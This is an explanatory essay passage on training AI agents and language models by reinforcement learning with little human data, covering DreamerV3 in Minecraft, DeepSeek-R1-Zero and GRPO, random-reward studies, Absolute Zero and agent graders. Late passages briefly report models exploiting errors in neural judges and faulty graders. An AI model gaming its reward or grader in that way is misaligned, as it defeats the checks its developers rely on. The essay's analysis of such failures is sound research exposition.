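The agent saw a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and received exact counts for more than 400 types of item. It also received the highest count of each item so far in the episode, indicating which milestones it had already reached. A human player can look up the current inventory but has to remember the earlier counts.

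### What the other algorithms could not do

All this help was not enough by itself. Hafner and colleagues trained three established algorithms, PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow, in the same environment, with the same rewards and the same 100 million steps. They chose PPO's settings to work across many tasks and tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft.

| Algorithm | Average return | Found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
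| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | In all ten runs |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | Never |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | Never |
| PPO | 5.1 | Never |

The modified game was therefore easy enough for ordinary algorithms to make tools, and some of their runs reached the iron pickaxe, one milestone before the diamond. Getting the diamond required something that only DreamerV3 had among these algorithms.

DreamerV3 also used its default settings, which its designers had chosen on other tasks. Machado and colleagues recommend separating tuning and test tasks in this way for Atari, but here the tasks came from very different domains. The separation was incomplete because the team kept improving the algorithm after seeing its first results in Minecraft. In early 2023, 24 of 40 runs found a diamond, while all ten runs of the revised algorithm found one.

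Every DreamerV3 run found a diamond, but at the end of training the agent found one in only 0.4% of episodes, or about one in 250. According to the project's web page for *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the first diamond came after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play. Scientific American (2025) reports nine days of continuous play, probably because a full training run takes nine days on one graphics processor. In the same article, the Harvard computer scientist Keyon Vafa called the results "fantastic" and described the paper's subject as a single algorithm that does well on many different tasks, which is also the claim the paper's evidence supports best.

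### Ordinary controls and the return of human data

People play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. To craft a tool, they open a menu and drag materials into the right places. MineRL's *General Information* describes environments with separate controls for keys such as forward, jump and attack, and a camera that can turn by any angle up to 180 degrees in one step. DreamerV3 instead chose one action at a time from a list that included turning the camera in one of four directions and crafting a whole tool at once.

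OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining) had obtained diamonds in 2022 using mouse and keyboard actions. It learned by imitating human players, including contractors OpenAI paid to record their play, and then improved through reinforcement learning. Hafner and colleagues put its training at nine days on 720 graphics processors, whereas DreamerV3 trained for nine days on one. But VPT had harder controls and DreamerV3 had no human examples, so the difference in computing power is weak evidence of which method learns more efficiently. Voyager, another Minecraft agent, obtains comparable items by having a language model call ready-made scripts, so it relies on human text and hand-written skills.

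DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, went back to using human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents it as the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from recorded experience, without practising in the game. Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT. The recordings were about 2,500 hours of people playing with mouse and keyboard, according to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The policy first imitated this recorded play, then improved inside the learned world model with rewards specific to Minecraft.

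Dreamer 4 therefore learned to use ordinary controls from human play, whereas DreamerV3 learned without human play but had simpler controls. Neither result shows that an agent can find diamonds with ordinary controls and no human play to learn from.

It is fair to say that DreamerV3 learned, without human gameplay data, to find diamonds occasionally in a version of Minecraft with one-step crafting, much faster digging and rewards for 12 milestones. It used settings that its designers had chosen on other tasks.

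## Language models trained by reinforcement learning "from zero"

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as a base model already trained on human text. The "zero" means only that it skipped the usual next stage, fine-tuning on solutions that people wrote or selected. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) describes the difference as rewarding correct answers instead of teaching the model to follow reasoning examples that people had selected. Only a developer that drops pretraining altogether, as Ineffable Intelligence plans to do, could also claim to train without human text.

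Critics and defenders of "zero" therefore disagree mainly about how much reinforcement learning adds to what the base model can already do.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero step by step

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek gives these details in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The company did not deliberately add machine-written text, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The text also included much mathematics and code, so the base model had already seen a lot of written-out reasoning. DeepSeek credits this text with the model's ability to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick the good ones.

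The model receives every problem in the same short prompt template. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the template presents a conversation between a user and an assistant, with an instruction for the assistant to think first and then answer, putting markers around each part. The template contains no advice on how to solve the problems.

DeepSeek's collection of reasoning problems includes 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 faulty programs to repair, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The company left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The model received no worked solutions at this stage, but DeepSeek needed a reference answer or a set of tests for every problem.

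A verifier compares the model's final answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it runs the code on the tests. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to responses that put the reasoning between the required markers. This format reward is mild solution guidance, since it reflects human knowledge that models do better when they write out their reasoning. DeepSeek avoided a neural network judge because the model tends to exploit such a judge's errors in large-scale training.

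The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples 16 responses to each problem and compares them with one another. If response $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It uses a clip like PPO's and a small penalty for drifting from a recent copy of the model.

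If all 16 responses are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time produces at least one correct response in 93% of groups. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 625 contains a correct response. The base model's ability therefore determines which problems it can learn from.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each and produced about 5.3 million responses. DeepSeek set a maximum length for each response, which works as a termination rule. When it doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, accuracy and response length jumped.

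On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. These results, published in 2025, put the model well above the average human competitor. But DeepSeek had used AIME as its main validation set during development, so the score partly reflects design choices that people made with that competition in mind.

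DeepSeek's early failures provide an informal ablation of the base model. Reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain on AIME when the company started from models with 7 or 16 billion parameters, but it worked with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion.

The better-known DeepSeek-R1 is a different system, and its developers do not describe it as trained "from zero". They first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples that human annotators had helped rewrite in a conversational style. They warn that its vivid, first-person way of thinking mostly reflects their own engineering.

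### What the base model could already do

During training, R1-Zero began to interrupt its own solutions with "wait" and go back over earlier steps. DeepSeek called one such interruption an "aha moment" and presented it as a strategy the model had developed by itself. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics problems with R1-Zero's template. The model already wrote "aha", "wait" and calls to verify the problem before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but its responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it.

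Longer responses are also not clear evidence of better reasoning. In the usual version of GRPO, the program divides each response's effect by its length. A wrong response with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000. This favours long wrong responses over short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong responses became much shorter.

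Their template experiments concern how researchers measure the gain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with three ways of presenting the problem. The scores are averages over five math benchmarks, and the last two columns are approximate.

| Presentation | Before training | After training | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9% | 40% | 32 points |
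| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 40% | 16 points |
| The bare problem | 33.1% | 40% | 7 points |

With a suitable set of training problems, the model reached about the same final performance whichever template was used. Most of the apparent gain with R1-Zero's template came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen handles questions best without a template because its developers pretrained it on questions joined to their answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked other papers for the same weakness by comparing the starting scores reported in those papers with official or standardised ones.

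This objection is much weaker for R1-Zero itself. Liu and colleagues found that the template helped DeepSeek's base models, which otherwise tended to continue the text of the problem instead of answering it.

What a model was pretrained on also affects how much it can gain from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model from Meta. After Liu and colleagues pretrained it further on mathematical text, the same procedure improved it much more.

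DeepSeek has partly answered the suspicion that its base model learned to reason from the output of other companies' reasoning models. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Qwen's own fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large gains without text from reasoning models, although Qwen2-Math had been built for mathematics and had plenty of human text to learn from. These gains in a 7-billion-parameter model also suggest that size was not the only problem with DeepSeek's early base models.

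### Random and wrong rewards

Random rewards can serve as the control for this kind of training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
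| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

A researcher who had tried only correct rewards might have credited them with the whole 29 points. Unlike Qwen, Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from random or wrong rewards and sometimes got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than all the models tested, correct rewards clearly worked better even for Qwen, and the other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

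Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen's tendency to reason by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training increased the share of answers with code from 65% to more than 90%, even when the rewards were random. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have lifted overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%. More frequent use of code would therefore explain about 8 points of the gain, but not the other 13.

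The template may account for much of the rest. Liu and colleagues found that the same model, with no further training, scored 50.6% with Qwen's template and 69.0% without it. Random rewards brought Shao and colleagues' model to about 71%. The two studies used somewhat different settings, but the comparison suggests that random-reward training mostly undid the harm from the template. Training with correct rewards did more, reaching 78.5%.

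Rewards assigned by coin toss can push a model in a useful direction, even though their effects should cancel out. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the push to clipping. GRPO, like PPO, clips changes in a token's probability, usually at 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, and they have equal effects. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the limit on decreases ever applies. Random updates therefore tend to make already likely tokens likelier, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

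Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the answers Qwen tended to give were often memorised. They showed models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark published after Qwen's release, Qwen never reproduced the missing text and answered only 2% of problems correctly. MATH-500 problems must therefore have been in Qwen's training text.

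They then generated new arithmetic problems, each with a fixed number of steps, and repeated the training. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

The correct reward in this experiment needed some design. The answers were long decimals, so the model almost never earned an all-or-nothing reward, and training tended to fail. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for close answers. If the correct answer is 50, an output of 50.5 loses 0.25 for the absolute error and 0.005 for the relative error, and earns 0.745.

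They concluded that memorised test problems explain the success of random rewards. Later results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used newly generated arithmetic problems and found large gains from random rewards in some OLMo models. OLMo's developers publish copies saved at many points during pretraining, so Mao and colleagues could look for when a model becomes trainable. Early copies hardly improved even with correct rewards, and later ones improved only with correct rewards. Random rewards could also work once OLMo had entered *mid-training*, a final stage with selected, higher-quality text.

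One experiment compared two copies of a model, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, just after mid-training began. Both learned from the same stored responses and the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

| Source of the responses | Model that learned | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
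| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

A small amount of text that people had selected changed what the same training could achieve. With random rewards, the average gain is a fairer measure than the best of 16 runs, because picking the best run requires the correct answers, which play no part in the training.

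The wording of the prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%.

Researchers have not settled which explanation is right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, lists clipping, memorised tests and the model's general strength as competing explanations, and notes that the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. It also warns that any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model. Test problems can also enter the training data during reinforcement learning, and *Detecting Data Contamination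 from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* reports that this stage had lacked specialised detection methods.

These results don't imply that R1-Zero would have reached 77.9% with random rewards. Shao and colleagues trained much smaller models for 300 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and correct rewards still did best. Their results cast more doubt on the many papers that tested a new reward only on Qwen than on R1-Zero.

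### Whether more attempts would have been enough

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

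$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. This can happen if, for example, the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate is 45% for the trained model and 5% for the base model. With 100 attempts per problem, it is 50% for the trained model and 99.4% for the base model.

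Yue and colleagues inferred that the correct lines of reasoning were all present in the base model. Reinforcement learning made them more frequent but somewhat less varied.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k also counts correct answers reached through bad reasoning. The objection is persuasive for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, because 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer.

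Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used a language model to check the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did better after reinforcement learning than before for every number of attempts up to 1,024. The result depends on the checking model's judgments, although they also checked its reliability by hand.

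They add a mathematical argument for why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose a fraction $p$ of responses contain correct reasoning. These reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and the others do so with a lower probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average advantage of a response with correct reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p$ is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.3, correct reasoning has an average advantage of 0.97 and faulty reasoning −0.24, so training favours the former. The argument requires the base model to produce some correct reasoning already. It explains how good reasoning becomes more common, but not how a model could find a kind of reasoning that it never produces.

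*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this limit with small language models whose entire pretraining the researchers controlled. The models learned from 9 million text games in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed, and after a few failures the player should try another tool, such as a hammer. The researchers varied how often the training games showed the player switching tools at the right moment.

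When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and training made the switch even rarer. Learning depended on the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run had an even chance of learning the switch if the expected number of such groups over all of training was about 35.

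With four to eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch even at the frequency of 1 in 232. The models also generalised. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points, because reinforcement learning had strengthened a general habit of switching after failure.

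This fits parts of both positions. Reinforcement learning needs successes to reinforce, and pretraining largely determines how often they occur. But reinforcement learning can also turn a behaviour that almost never appears in the base model into its normal behaviour, which most users would call a new ability. In R1-Zero, reinforcement learning without human-written reasoning examples raised the share of AIME problems the model solved from about 16% to about 78%. The training relied on human problems with known answers and on a base model that had already learned from human reasoning.

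### Absolute Zero and its supplied parts

Some researchers have also removed the problems supplied by humans. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), whose subtitle includes the phrase "zero data", Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe a language model that writes its own programming problems and then solves them.

Each problem consists of a short Python program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. For example, a program might reverse a list and drop the first item, turning the input [3, 1, 2] into the output [1, 3]. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces [1, 3], or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. A code executor runs the programs and checks the answers, so nobody has to write an answer key.

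The model also earns reward for proposing useful problems. If it solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts, the reward for proposing it is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The reward is zero for problems it always solves or never solves.

| Item supplied | Role | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained language model | Source of most initial ability | Partly; gains varied with the model |
| Code executor | Specification; checks every answer | No |
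| Three fixed types of problem | Guidance | Yes; removing types hurt mathematics |
| Seed program that returns its input unchanged | Guidance, but very little | No |
| Reward for problems of medium difficulty | Guidance | Partly; training only the solver did slightly worse |
| Prompts and format rules | Guidance | No |

Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in code, the method raised average accuracy from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks. The combined average rose by 10.2 points, compared with only 3.2 points when starting from Llama-3.1-8B.

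The seed is so simple that it hardly weakens the claim. The pretrained model matters far more, because it had already learned to write Python from code that people wrote. "Zero data" is accurate only for the problems used in reinforcement learning. The gain in mathematics is also harder to interpret because the starting model belongs to the Qwen2.5 family. A run with the same prompts and random rewards would help show how much the self-made problems contributed.

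In AlphaZero, the rules of chess provide a complete game in which self-play can keep producing stronger opponents. Zhao and colleagues had to choose an equivalent for reasoning, and they chose Python, which can express a very wide range of problems precisely enough for a machine to check them.

### Environments and graders for agents

Developers of language-model agents similarly replace collected examples with environments that people build. A coding agent reads files, changes them and runs programs over many steps. To train it, people prepare a starting state, such as a copy of a faulty program, and write a description of the task. They also supply tools, a limit on time or length, and a grader that determines whether the result deserves a reward. These parts serve the same functions as the Atari agent's screen, joystick, end of episode and score.

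DeepSeek's program-repair problems are a simple case. Each contains a description of a real bug from GitHub, the buggy code, and tests that the code fails. The model earns its reward when the repaired code passes all the tests. It can learn without being shown the human fix, but people reported the bug and wrote the tests.

Even when a model learns from automatic grading instead of human solutions, those solutions can also shape the grader. DeepSeek often had no official tests for the programming problems used to prepare R1, so it prompted an earlier model to write programs that generate test inputs. It then used correct solutions submitted to contest websites to discard faulty tests, and incorrect submissions to select tests that catch mistakes.

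Errors in a grader can train the wrong behavior into a model, and the effect depends on the model as well as the grader. *Checking the Checkers* explains that a model cannot exploit an error if it is too weak to produce the response that triggers it. In work covered by the review, Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting a grader even after researchers primed it to do so, whereas Qwen models of similar size did not. A grader that works well enough for one model may therefore need improvement for a stronger one.

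DeepSeek found that a language model can reliably judge short answers against a reference, but is less reliable on long pieces of writing, where correctness is partly a matter of opinion. The available graders thus influence which abilities developers train. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on calculations with a single answer and not on proofs, because its verifier could not check proofs.

Task difficulty is another design choice. A model learns nothing from a group of attempts if they all fail or all succeed. Builders can use Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' count to estimate in advance whether a rare behaviour will succeed often enough for the model to learn it. In their own environment, they also limited the number of moves to between four and seven, which made the decision to switch tools the model's last chance to succeed.

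Developers can instead improve the starting model. In *Tailored Primitive Initialization Is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a stronger language model to analyze a smaller one's mistakes and write varied examples of reasoning, which the smaller model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning. No person wrote these examples, but the stronger model had learned from human text, so they count as "no human demonstrations" only in a narrow sense.

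With all these methods, people write fewer solutions, but the tasks, tools and tests they design matter more. Counting only training examples would leave out most of this design work.

People also design the setup used to test a finished agent, and it can change the result a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026). Astra therefore scored lower than Fable with the standard setup, although its best score was 21 points higher. Even so, most of the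 progress since March 2026, when the test appeared and leading models scored under 1%, did not depend on the adapted setup.
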